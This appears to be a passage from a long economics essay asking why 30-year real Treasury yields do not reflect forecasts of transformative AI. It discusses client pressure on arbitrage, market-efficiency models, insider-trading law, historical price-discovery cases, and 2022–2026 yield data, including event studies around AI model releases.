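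Hedge funds can restrict withdrawals, but Shleifer and Vishny mention lock-ups of only one to three years, and a thesis may take ten years to prove correct. Investors in a closed-end fund can't withdraw their money and can only sell their shares to someone else. Such funds held $20 billion of US shares in 1993, about 0.3% of the total, because few people want to be stuck with a bad manager. A lock-up also doesn't restrain lenders, as the hedge fund Situational Awareness discovered in July 2026. Within a firm, a boss can also close a trader's position if they doubt the trader.

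AI company employees who invest their own wealth have no clients to answer to, and an unusually large share of them probably expect transformative AI. But much of their wealth is in their employers' shares, which they may be unable to sell or borrow against.

No public statistic covers all this capital, so these estimates are rough. Published figures from the mid-2020s suggest that family offices worldwide hold about $3 trillion, US university endowments a little under $1 trillion and US foundations perhaps $1.5 trillion, for a total of $5 trillion to $6 trillion. If believers control 2% of that, they have about $110 billion. If employees of AI companies own a tenth of the shares, they hold another $100 billion for every $1 trillion the companies are worth.

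Investors who face no client pressure hold a lot of money, but those among them who expect transformative AI hold too little to raise long-term yields much. If AI companies are worth $1 trillion, these believers would have around $210 billion. If they shorted long-term bonds worth half their wealth, their sales of about $105 billion would raise the 30-year yield by 2 to 6 basis points. The effect would roughly double if AI companies were worth $3 trillion. The share of believers is a guess, but it would have to be many times larger to raise the yield by even half a percentage point.

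### Rewards for being right alone

Client pressure should matter less to a fund that attracts clients because of its unusual view. Clients of a fund that openly bets on AI know why it loses money when yields fall, and they may already share its forecast. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, a is low, meaning that clients withdraw little money in response to losses. They may also have invested only a small part of their wealth, which makes it easier to wait.

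The rewards can also be large. Suppose a fund charges 2% of its assets each year and a fifth of its profits, and shorts 30-year bonds worth as much as the fund. Suppose also that there is a 27% chance of a three-point repricing within three years. If the repricing doesn't happen, the clients leave and the manager loses five years of future fees.

A manager with $1 billion would earn $66 million from a successful bet on the repricing, or $18 million on average once the chance of failure is counted. The risk of losing clients costs $73 million on average, so the manager would lose money on the bet on average. For a new fund with $50 million, that risk costs only about $3.7 million on average. If success brought the fund $1 billion from new clients, five years of the basic fee alone would be worth $100 million, or $27 million on average. Career risk therefore discourages managers of large funds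 much more than it does newcomers.

Established managers may nonetheless have the most freedom to bet on AI, though they may also have the least to gain from doing so. Shleifer and Vishny expect clients to leave young funds faster, because established managers have a record to point to. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* finds in a model that decision makers with strong reputations are less likely to follow the herd, since one bad outcome does them less harm.

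A forced exit doesn't have to end a career either. Davis and Becker (2026) report in *Hedge funds return to JGB flatteners after brutal stop-outs* that in September 2026 hedge funds were again betting on long-term Japanese yields falling relative to shorter ones, although heavy losses had recently forced them out of the same trade.

Shleifer and Vishny concede that investors with their own money could step in when funds have to sell. They doubt that this happens often, because most arbitrage requires specialist knowledge of one market. This argument is less convincing for Treasuries, which thousands of institutions trade every day, and any of these institutions could short a 30-year bond if it came to believe the forecast.

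Client pressure also can't explain why Situational Awareness concentrated on shares instead of shorting bonds. Its clients gave it billions of dollars to bet on AI and accepted very large swings in the fund's value.

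## Whether market efficiency applies to beliefs held by technology insiders

Investors in the hedge fund Situational Awareness highly value its founder's closeness to AI companies, according to an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times. For example, the fund arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and the chipmaker SK Hynix. Many people who expect transformative AI are also insiders who work at AI companies, invest in them or know people who do. They may know something that bond traders don't. The 30-year yield may already reflect it, depending on what they know and which version of the efficient-market hypothesis is true.

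### Which form of efficiency the argument needs

Economists distinguish three forms of the efficient market hypothesis. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so studying price charts earns no excess return. In the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information, so reading company accounts or research papers earns no excess return. In the strong form, prices also reflect private information, so even an executive could not profit by trading on unpublished results. Hardly anyone accepts the strong form literally. US courts use something close to the semi-strong form. *Informational Efficiency in the Context of Securities Litigation* explains that in *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court let investors presume that the price of a security in an efficient market reflects all public, material information.

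Chow and colleagues also define the hypothesis in terms of public information, and they treat it as a reasonable starting assumption without trying to prove it. In January 2023, this version gave a reader with no inside knowledge reason to defer to the bond market, since bond traders could read Ajeya Cotra's forecasts too. An AI company employee who had watched an unreleased model do something startling had reason to defer only if the strong form of the hypothesis held.

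Even the semi-strong form of market efficiency can mean either that nobody can reliably make money by trading on public information or that prices are right given that information. The January 2023 essay infers the second from the first by assuming that investors will trade against a wrong price until it is right. The April 2023 reply, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, argues that this assumption fails for transformative AI because investors can't expect to get rich from the bet. If the reply is correct, yields could be far too low without offering anyone an easy profit. The bond market would then pass most tests of efficiency even though its yields were poor evidence about AI.

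The essay claims only that today's price is the best available guess of the future price. That guess is a forecast of what other investors will pay, and it can be good even if all of them are wrong about the 2040s.

Insiders might have private information, such as the test results of an unreleased model. They might interpret public information better than other people because they work with AI every day. Or they might just share an outlook that spread among friends and colleagues, in which case they could all be wrong together.

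### How a secret gets into a price

The economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model is the standard account of how private information reaches prices. In it, an insider knows what a security will be worth tomorrow. Other people trade it today for unrelated reasons, and dealers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders. Dealers lower the price when they see a surplus of sell orders, because it might come from an insider with bad news. The insider knows this and therefore places smaller orders.

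Let p₀ be the opening price, v the value that only the insider knows, s the standard deviation of v as dealers see it, and n the standard deviation of the unrelated orders. In equilibrium

insider's order = (n/s) · (v − p₀)

price = p₀ + (s/2n) · (total orders)

Suppose, in Kyle's model, that a bond opens at $100 and the insider knows it will be worth $90 tomorrow. The standard deviation of the bond's value is $10, and that of uninformed traders' net orders is one million bonds. The insider sells one million bonds, the price falls to $95 on average, and the insider makes about $5 million. The price now reflects half of the insider's information. Kyle also solved a version with many rounds of trading, in which the insider sells gradually and the price reflects all of the information by the time the news comes out.

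The size of the market does not change this result. If n is 100 million bonds, the insider can hide a larger order, so they sell 100 million and the price again falls to $95. This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that a few well-informed traders can set the price even in a market as large as that for Treasuries. It fits Basil Halperin's view that the best-informed traders set prices, which he repeated in the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*.

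The insider in Kyle's model has unlimited money and doesn't mind risk. An insider who can sell only one million bonds in the larger market lowers the price by 5 cents at most. If dealers know that insiders can trade so little, they will barely change their prices in response to orders. Kyle's insider also knows tomorrow's price, whereas an AI researcher with a secret result knows something about an AI model and has to guess how it will affect 30-year bond prices.

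Secrets can also leak into prices even if the people who first held them never trade. Halperin cites a study of CIA-backed coups during the Cold War, in which shares of companies that stood to benefit rose before the coup attempts. He concedes that prices would not reflect an AI built in a basement by ten people who told nobody. He thinks it more likely that AI will develop gradually, with much of the information public and some of the rest leaking out. In the podcast he accepts that companies could keep more of their progress secret if that progress came to depend on AI systems doing the research.

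### What the law allows insiders to trade

The main US rule against insider trading, Rule 10b-5, forbids fraud in connection with buying or selling any security, including Treasury bonds. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that people commit such fraud if they secretly trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it, even if they have no connection to the security's issuer. An AI company employee who shorted Treasuries because of an unreleased result could therefore break the law. A similar rule covers futures and swaps.

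The authorities have enforced these rules in the market for 30-year bonds. In October 2001 a consultant learned shortly before the public that the Treasury would stop selling them, and tipped off an economist at Goldman Sachs. Goldman bought bonds before the announcement raised their price. The economist went to prison, and the bank paid more than $9 million to settle with regulators.

The rule from *O'Hagan* protects the owner of a secret, so an AI company that traded Treasuries on its own results would generally not break it. Prosecutors also have to show that the information was material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered it important. That could be difficult as long as bond investors think an AI model's test scores are irrelevant to 30-year yields.

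These rules don't stop anyone from trading on an opinion formed from public evidence, and most forecasts of transformative AI are opinions of this kind. Insider-trading law may therefore plausibly explain why bond prices don't reflect particular laboratory results, but it doesn't explain well why they don't reflect the general view that AI will transform the economy.

### What it costs to be informed

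Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that prices cannot fully reflect information that costs money to acquire. If they did, nobody would pay for the information, because investors could infer it from the price for free. But if nobody paid for it, prices could not reflect it at all. The market therefore settles where prices reflect only some of the information, and investors who pay for it do exactly as well, after costs, as those who don't.

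In their model, this happens when

uncertainty of uninformed investors / uncertainty of informed investors = e^(c/T)

Uncertainty here is the standard deviation of the security's future value, c is the cost of the information, and T is an investor's risk tolerance in dollars. If someone with a risk tolerance of $1 million would have to give up $100,000 of income to study AI properly, the ratio is e^0.1, so people who rely on the price alone are about 11% more uncertain than those who have studied AI. If the typical investor is a fund with a risk tolerance of $1 billion, the same cost is tiny relative to its risk tolerance, and the gap shrinks to 0.01%.

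Halperin takes much the same view of AI. Someone who spends all day reading AI research should expect to earn a return roughly equal to what that time is worth. That allows for modest errors in prices, but people who expect transformative AI claim that 30-year yields are several percentage points too low. A manager with $100 billion of bonds and an average duration of 6 gains or loses $60 million when yields move by one basis point, so hiring ten AI researchers at $1 million each would be cheap. The manager would find it harder to tell which researchers are right, because they have read the same papers and still disagree.

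### When investors read the same facts differently

J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps described a market of this kind in 1978. Nobody in their model can sell short. All investors have the same information but interpret it differently, and none changes their mind on seeing that others disagree. The no-trade theorem, by contrast, assumes that everyone interprets evidence in the same way.

A hypothetical bond will be worth $60 in two years if AI transforms the economy and $100 if it doesn't. In one year, an AI system will take a difficult public test. Two groups of investors, each rich enough to buy all the bonds, agree that the system has a 50% chance of passing and that the chance of a transformation is also 50%. One group thinks the test matters a great deal, and will raise its estimate of the chance of a transformation to 80% if the system passes and lower it to 20% if it fails. The other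 is sceptical of testing and will stay at 50% either way.

| | Enthusiasts' valuation | Test sceptics' valuation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a pass | $68 | $80 | $80 |
| After a fail | $92 | $80 | $92 |
| Today | $80 | $80 | $86 |

Every investor thinks the bond is worth $80 today if held for two years, but will pay $86 because in a year they can sell it to whichever group then values it more. The yield is therefore lower than any investor thinks AI justifies.

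Investors can short Treasuries, so this effect should be much weaker in practice, though some of it must remain because shorting is costly and risky. The example matters more here because neither group is informed in Kyle's sense. Both have all the facts, and neither has private information that could enter the price. In 2023 or 2026, the price could only combine opinions about what the evidence meant, even though people will say that the market ignored the evidence if AI does transform the economy.

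An efficient market should incorporate a laboratory's secret into prices once enough people trade on it, and should reward careful readers of public research for their effort. If insiders merely share an outlook, there is no information to incorporate. Outsiders cannot distinguish a better reading of the research from a shared outlook until events show whether the forecasts were right, which will take a long time for forecasts about the 2040s.

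### Whether bond traders had thought about AI at all

An early commenter on the January 2023 essay doubted that traders had given transformative AI any thought. Share prices predict companies' success, the commenter argued, because many traders study products, markets and managers, and because those who do it well get more money to trade with. Nothing similar had happened with AI and interest rates, and the commenter guessed that trading firms' internal messages would contain no estimate of the probability of transformative AI.

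A defender of the essay replied that this amounts to rejecting the semi-strong form, at least for AI, because the forecasts were public. If prices didn't reflect them, anyone who took them seriously could profit, and the essay explained how. A third commenter suggested that traders might have ignored AI timelines because there was no way to profit from them. The defender thought that trading firms would then have studied the question and concluded that the trade couldn't work, which is different from never having considered it.

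The defender is right that the objection denies market efficiency, but that doesn't make it wrong. Chow and colleagues present efficiency as a starting assumption, and evidence about what traders think about is a reason to revise it. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, their appendix to the essay, noted that nobody pays analysts to estimate the odds of extinction, and also concluded that we should not expect the efficient market hypothesis to hold for interest rates.

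Halperin has since conceded much of the factual point. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that very few people in finance had been thinking about transformative AI two or three years earlier. The idea was spreading fairly quickly by September 2025, but banks' and consultancies' average ten-year growth forecasts had barely changed. He also said that interest rates were especially useful evidence before ChatGPT, when few people anywhere were working on AI timelines. That is hard to reconcile with his first point, because if bond traders were among the people who weren't thinking about AI, bond prices were least informative when other evidence was scarcest.

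One commenter who bet on higher rates found some direct evidence of inattention. They spent nearly two months trying to sell futures on short-term interest rates in December 2032, lowering their price as they went, but found almost no interest. They then switched to contracts for September 2029 and sold a decent number within days. Few people trade such distant contracts, so this is weak evidence about the much busier market for 30-year bonds. Still, no buyer came forward who was confident enough that rates would be normal in the 2030s to take what would have been an attractive offer.

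Several commenters compared AI to the 2020 pandemic, when share prices fell well after attentive people had become alarmed. A pandemic was a familiar risk, and public figures had warned of one for years. If investors were slow to react to that, they may be slower to react to something that has never happened. But the delay in 2020 lasted only weeks, so the comparison fits better with investors noticing AI late than with their never noticing it.

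### The Challenger explosion

Chow and colleagues support their faith in markets with two cases in which share prices seemed to reveal a hidden fact. The first is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reconstructs that day's trading in the shares of the four main shuttle contractors.

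| Company | Share of sales from NASA | Fall in share price that day |
|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| Rockwell International | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| Martin Marietta | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Lockheed | 8.5% | 2.1% |

News of the Challenger explosion reached traders at 11:47. Five minutes later, so many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its shares. Two weeks later, the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the rubber seals in Thiokol's booster rockets lost their resilience in the cold. An official commission confirmed in June that the seals had caused the disaster.

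A blog post, *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), suggests that Thiokol's stock may have fallen furthest simply because the company depended more on NASA. Maloney and Mulherin had already tested this and calculated that Thiokol's larger exposure would explain a fall of about 4.5%, but the stock fell 12%. The drop reduced the company's value by about $200 million, close to what the disaster eventually cost it in settlements, forfeited fees and the profits it gave up on repair work and a later contract.

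How the market singled out Thiokol is still a mystery. Thiokol's engineers had recommended that morning that NASA postpone the launch because of the cold, so some people knew about the seals. But Maloney and Mulherin found no reported trades by company insiders that day, although junior engineers would not have had to report theirs. Everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt together avoided only about $114,000 in losses. Buying the other three companies' shares on the way down and selling them at the close would have earned 0.5%, less than the gain in the Dow Jones index. Much of the fall in Thiokol's price happened while trading was suspended.

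This supports Halperin's view that prices can move a long way with little trading. But it is a single case, and it became famous because the market was right. With four companies, a random guess would have identified the responsible one a quarter of the time.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence research organization RAND, used share prices to work out which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. RAND suppressed the paper. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise with old price records and got a less dramatic result than Chow and colleagues describe. In their version, lithium shares rose by 461% after the first tests while those of other metal producers stayed flat.

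Shares in Lithium Corporation of America rose 461% over the whole of 1954. They rose 28% in March, the month of the first American test of a bomb fuelled with lithium. Three producers of other metals that Alchian might have suspected of being the bomb's fuel gained between 61% and 64% over the year, and the Dow gained 43%. The idea of a lithium bomb was already public, since *Popular Science* had speculated about it in 1952.

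Newhard finds that Lithium Corporation's shares rose by 73% in the two months before the test, which suggests that somebody knew what was coming. They rose by about another 25% before newspapers reported that the device had been a hydrogen bomb. But the company's sales doubled in 1955 and again in 1956, so investors may have been reacting to growing orders rather than to any insight into bomb design.

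In both cases, a few people knew a fact that mattered enormously to one company. The question had a definite answer that came out within months or a few years, and trading in the shares was thin enough for a handful of buyers or sellers to move the price. Nobody knows such a fact about the 2040s, and few people can trade enough to move the 30-year yield. Halperin himself warns against reading much into these anecdotes. He also accepts that markets are worse at forecasting distant events, and considers low interest rates most useful as evidence against transformative AI arriving within a few years. The January 2023 essay includes tests of markets' long-range forecasts among its suggestions for further research.

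### Silicon Valley and Wall Street in 2026

By 2026, people in San Francisco were committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to the belief that AI would soon bring something like another industrial revolution. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin discussed why interest rates didn't reflect this belief. The 30-year real yield was then 2.75%, which was high by recent standards but far below what an expectation of 30% growth would produce. He trusts the bond market on this and doubts that growth will be close to that fast within five or ten years, perhaps even twenty.

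Halperin thinks the disagreement could end without either side being ruined. AI companies could keep growing very quickly and make a great deal of money while the wider economy has a boom like that of the late 1990s. Silicon Valley's investments and Wall Street's view of interest rates would then both prove right. Even growth of 5% a year, which Halperin would find astounding, would be hard to detect in yields. He is still more optimistic about transformative AI than the market is, as he said on the earlier podcast, and now spends at least half his working time on the economics of AI.

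The Economist describes AI labs and financial markets as cultures that no longer understand each other. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, found with the company's AI model Claude. Anthropic's shares fell. The fall may have had other causes, but investors did not treat the proof as a reason to pay much more for the company. In a letter to his investors that month, Leopold Aschenbrenner of Situational Awareness wrote that the gap between AI labs and markets was the widest since ChatGPT appeared.

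Little of the believers' view is still secret. The 167-page letter soon circulated well beyond the fund's clients. According to Mint, Aschenbrenner expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027, and "a civilization of alien geniuses" to arrive by 2028 unless governments ban it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes long essays on where AI is heading. Any bond trader can read these forecasts for free. If the semi-strong form of market efficiency holds, yields already reflect them and have stayed at ordinary levels because most investors have considered the forecasts and don't believe them.

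Bond traders now discuss AI, so it has become harder to argue that they have never thought about it. Wolfers (2026), in *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, cites AI infrastructure construction alongside the US government when explaining why yields have risen. But companies would have to borrow for data centres even if AI turned out to be an ordinary industry, so a trader can follow that borrowing closely without considering whether AI will multiply growth or kill everyone.

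Investors can also ignore a public argument for a long time and then suddenly act on it. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028, described AI destroying so many office jobs that demand collapsed. It spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin saw the episode as a sign of how forward-looking markets are, although he didn't think the essay's economics made sense. The essay revealed no new facts, so if it caused the fall, that is hard to reconcile with semi-strong efficiency, because investors would have been reacting to a story they could have thought of themselves.

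Aschenbrenner's letter had a similar effect on one small company. He recommended Sharon, a little-known seller of computing power, and its shares rose by more than 50% after the letter spread. Investors evidently listen to insiders about which companies will profit from AI. Far more money would have to follow a forecast of 30-year interest rates for it to have such an effect.

Insiders' remaining private knowledge is narrower. They know how unreleased models perform and how much those models speed up their own research. They also have a feel for the technology that is hard to convey in an essay and that outsiders can't easily tell apart from enthusiasm.

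### Why outsiders may be right to discount insiders

People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it. Suppose that 5% of engineers hold this belief and that they are 20 times as likely as other engineers to join an AI company. Believers will then make up 51% of the company's staff before anyone has learned anything on the job. That percentage reflects who joins the company. Data on how many employees changed their minds after joining, and in which direction, would be more informative.

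Insiders also gain when others come to agree with them. Anthropic is one of the largest holdings of Aschenbrenner's fund, and he is married to Amodei's chief of staff. He forecasts that the company's annualized revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, about 15 times its level when he wrote. He may well believe this, since his fund has so much invested in the company, but people are often wrong about forecasts they sincerely believe.

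An outsider can roughly estimate how much to discount an insider's prediction. Suppose the head of an AI company would predict a transformation 95% of the time if one were coming, and 80% of the time if it weren't, because people who doubt AI seldom found AI companies. Someone who gave the transformation a 5% chance before hearing the prediction should raise that to 5.9%. The same prediction from a second company head with the same background and incentives adds even less, because the two are likely to be wrong for the same reasons.

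Some statements by insiders run against their own interests and deserve more weight. Amodei has called for limits on AI development, and Aschenbrenner estimates that heavy restrictions would cut his $1.2 trillion forecast to $420 billion. A chief executive who only wanted to raise the share price would be unlikely to ask for such limits, although rules can protect a leading company from competitors. Dated forecasts are also useful. By the end of 2027, outsiders will be able to judge whether Claude does 95% of Anthropic's research, if the company gives them access to the evidence.

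Insiders' financial interests are no reason to discount results that anyone can check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct or incorrect regardless of who owns shares in the company whose AI produced it. A bond investor who accepts the proof still has to decide what it implies for economic growth over 30 years. That depends on how quickly hospitals, builders and regulators adopt such AI systems, which AI researchers have no inside information about.

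## What long-term yields have done since 2022

Bond investors have had almost four years to act on the public case for transformative AI since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay. The 30-year US real yield has doubled in that time. Most of the rise came in 2023 and 2026, and the yield hardly changed for two years in between.

| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| December 2022 (monthly average) | 1.40% |
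| October 2023 (monthly average) | 2.48% |
| September 2024 (monthly average) | 1.93% |
| October 2025 (monthly average) | 2.41% |
| May 2026 (monthly average) | 2.73% |
| 20 August 2026 (auction) | 2.97% |
| 19 November 2026 | 3.24% |
| 3 December 2026 | 3.31% |

The monthly averages come from FRED, the 19 November figure from the Federal Reserve, and the latest figure from 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report. The yield climbed late in December 2022, so that month's average is below the year-end figure of 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi count 30 dates on which the leading AI companies released major models, and 22 of them fall in the flat stretch from October 2023 to October 2025.

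Real yields at Treasury auctions have also risen. The Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.473% in February 2026, according to its *Treasury Auction Results* (2026), and at 2.973% in August. Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, calls the August yield the highest for the term since October 2001. The Treasury sold no 30-year TIPS between then and 2010, so the record covers fewer years of auctions than the date suggests.

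On 19 November 2026 the U.S. Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.903%, the highest since July 2002, according to the German market report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). A year earlier the yield was 1.843%, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025).

Part of the November record came from a fall in the gap between nominal and real yields, roughly the inflation rate investors expect. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) reports that the ten-year gap shrank from 2.36 percentage points at the end of October to 2.15 a month later, as oil prices fell and investors sold AI shares. The nominal ten-year yield was 5.05% when the auction closed, so with October's gap the real yield would have been about 2.69%. Enna doubted that investors really expected inflation as low as 2.15% and attributed the figure to that week's market turmoil.

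Over the longer period from the end of February to late September, higher real yields, as measured by TIPS, accounted for most of the rise in ten-year yields (Chinn 2026, *Is It Real?*).

### Why yields rose in 2026

Analysts broadly agree on the causes of the rise in yields but seldom quantify them. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that the US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion in 2026, or 6% of GDP. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and other large AI companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Central banks had stopped buying bonds, investors expected them to raise interest rates, and the US economy was growing fairly fast. A trader quoted in Bloomberg's *US Sells 10-Year Debt at Highest Yields Since Financial Crisis* also cited war and above-target inflation.

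TIPS already compensate their owners for inflation, so inflation can raise a real yield only indirectly, usually by leading the Federal Reserve to raise short-term rates. On 4 December the government reported that employment had fallen by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 88,000. Investors still expected the Fed to raise its rate the following week, but the ten-year nominal yield fell by 6.8 basis points that day, according to RTTNews' *Treasuries Move Notably Higher Following Soft Jobs Data* (2026). As a rough rule, believers who sold short $100 billion of long-term bonds would raise the 30-year yield by 2 to 6 basis points, which is less than the ten-year yield moved after this one jobs report.

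A year's deficit of $1.9 trillion adds about as much interest-rate risk as short sales of $380 billion of long bonds, which would raise yields by 6 to 24 basis points under the same rule. But investors had expected most of this borrowing, so only the surprises should have moved yields in 2026. When the Treasury surprised investors in August by announcing its larger buybacks, 30-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points, as Enna reports, before it had bought any of the extra bonds.

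Strategists at ING, a Dutch bank, attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, behind inflation and deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attribute about 70% of the AI effect to expected productivity growth and only 25% to AI companies' borrowing. For each percentage point that yields rose, AI would then account for about 20 basis points, including 14 from expected growth and 5 from borrowing. This estimate is an informed guess, because it depends on a model of what yields would have been without AI, and economists can't yet explain why r* has risen since 2020.

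### Building data centres and believing in transformative AI

A company that sells bonds to pay for a data centre raises yields regardless of what anyone thinks about the 2040s, because it has to persuade someone to lend it money they would otherwise lend to the government or spend. Mike Dolan, a columnist for Reuters, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach $7.6 trillion over five years. He reports that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, expect AI to raise r*, because it increases investment relative to saving and should make the economy more productive. But estimates of r* have moved closely with workers' share of national income, and Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard, thinks yields probably won't stay high unless that share recovers.

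ING's estimate that AI companies' borrowing added 5 basis points to the 30-year yield is plausible. If the $220 billion of bonds these companies had sold by August had an average duration of 10 years, they added as much interest-rate risk as $110 billion of long-term Treasury bonds, enough to raise the yield by 2 to 7 basis points.

The 14 basis points for expected growth are harder to interpret. By the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, they match a confident expectation that consumption will grow 0.14 percentage points a year faster, the kind of modest optimism that a new technology often inspires. In the model Chow and colleagues published in January 2023, they also match roughly a 3% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A bond investor could hold either view, or some mixture, and pay the same price.

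The dot-com boom suggests that ordinary optimism can push real yields well above today's, without investors expecting 30% growth. ING notes that the ten-year real yield reached 4% then, compared with about 2.9% in October 2026, although it thinks the case for faster productivity growth is now arguably stronger. *US-Anleihen* (2026) puts the peak at 4.41%, in January 2000. TIPS were only three years old then and harder to sell, which raised their yields somewhat.

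Believers who run AI companies can also move yields without betting on them. A company that sells a 30-year bond to buy chips adds to the supply of long bonds, as a short seller does, but it faces no margin calls and has no clients who might withdraw their money. In seven and a half months, AI companies sold about twice the $105 billion of bonds that believers free of client pressure might be able to short. But these sales are poor evidence of what the companies' executives believe about transformative AI, since companies would also borrow to build an ordinary industry.

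### Yields around the releases of AI models

The level of yields reflects all these causes at once. Economists can better isolate the effect of AI news by looking at the days around a major model release, assuming that other news falls on those days only by chance. Andrews and Farboodi (version dated July 2026) did this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model.

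Treasury yields fell around AI model releases. Compared with 30 trading days before a release, the average decline exceeded ten basis points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks afterwards. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access. The evaluation group METR, for instance, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

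With 30 releases in 38 months, most weeks are close to a release, and in 2025 many of the periods around releases overlap. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. They then estimated in two ways how often changes this large would occur by chance.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random ones, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeats this 5,000 times. It assumes that a company was equally likely to release its model on any trading day of the year. This would be wrong if, for example, one company's release prompts its rivals to hurry theirs. The time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the release dates in their real order and shifting the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave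 similarly throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

They also divided the releases by whether the median forecast on Metaculus moved earlier or later around the time of each one. The forecast is for when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on several tests of knowledge. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The table gives the probability of yield changes at least as extreme as those observed if AI releases had no effect, corrected for the number of maturities tested.

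| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Time shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | Permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier | Time shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later | Permutation | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Forecast moved later | Time shift | 100% | 100% |

The evidence for an effect is good in the weeks closest to a release, but the evidence that it lasts six weeks is much weaker. The evidence is also stronger for the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. In a separate comparison, the earlier the forecast date for general AI moved, the more 20-year yields tended to fall within 15 trading days of a release, with a correlation of almost 0.6. Over 30 trading days, the correlation drops below 0.3.

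If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the 13 releases that moved the forecast later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the releases that moved the forecast earlier.

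With so few events, a coincidence could greatly affect the results. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Three more releases came in November and early December 2023, during the 30-year real yield's steepest fall of the period. Andrews and Farboodi re-estimated the results, dropping each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the releases that moved the forecast earlier, but dropping some sets of two or three dates made the fall statistically insignificant. The result for long maturities also held after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

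Something other than the risk of extinction must also have moved prices. Ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS would both be worthless after an extinction, so a change in its probability should move their prices by the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS around the releases. Investors may have come to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

To work out what the fall implied about beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi looked at the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for the period beyond the next ten years. After an average release, these rates were 0.098 percentage points below their usual trend. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered the most distant rates more, but they found hardly any sign of that. So under the Ramsey rule with σ = 2, the fall means that either expected annual growth fell by 0.049 points or the perceived yearly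 chance of extinction, or of such abundance that money stops mattering, fell by 0.098 points.

The estimated effects are hard to believe when added up. Thirty releases would have cut expected growth by 1.47 points a year, or lowered yields by about 2.9 points. FRED's average for the 30-year real yield rose from 1.60% in November 2022 to 2.58% in December 2025, so if the releases lowered yields by almost three points, everything else must have raised them by almost four. Andrews and Farboodi concede that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and turn to theories in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth.

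### Open-weight and closed-weight models

The companies in that study mostly keep their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. Other developers publish theirs, so anyone can download and run the model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 47 models, 23 open-weight and 24 closed-weight. In the 15 trading days on either side of a typical release, long-term yields fell by about ten basis points for closed models and rose by about ten for open ones. For all models together, the change was close to zero.

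The evidence is stronger for the fall in yields around closed releases, and for the difference between closed and open releases, than for the rise around open releases. In some of Björkegren's tests, that rise was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields.

This makes it less likely that yields were responding to the arrival date of transformative AI, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later, and Andrews and Farboodi's main result depends on that distinction. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, their result kept its direction but became less significant.

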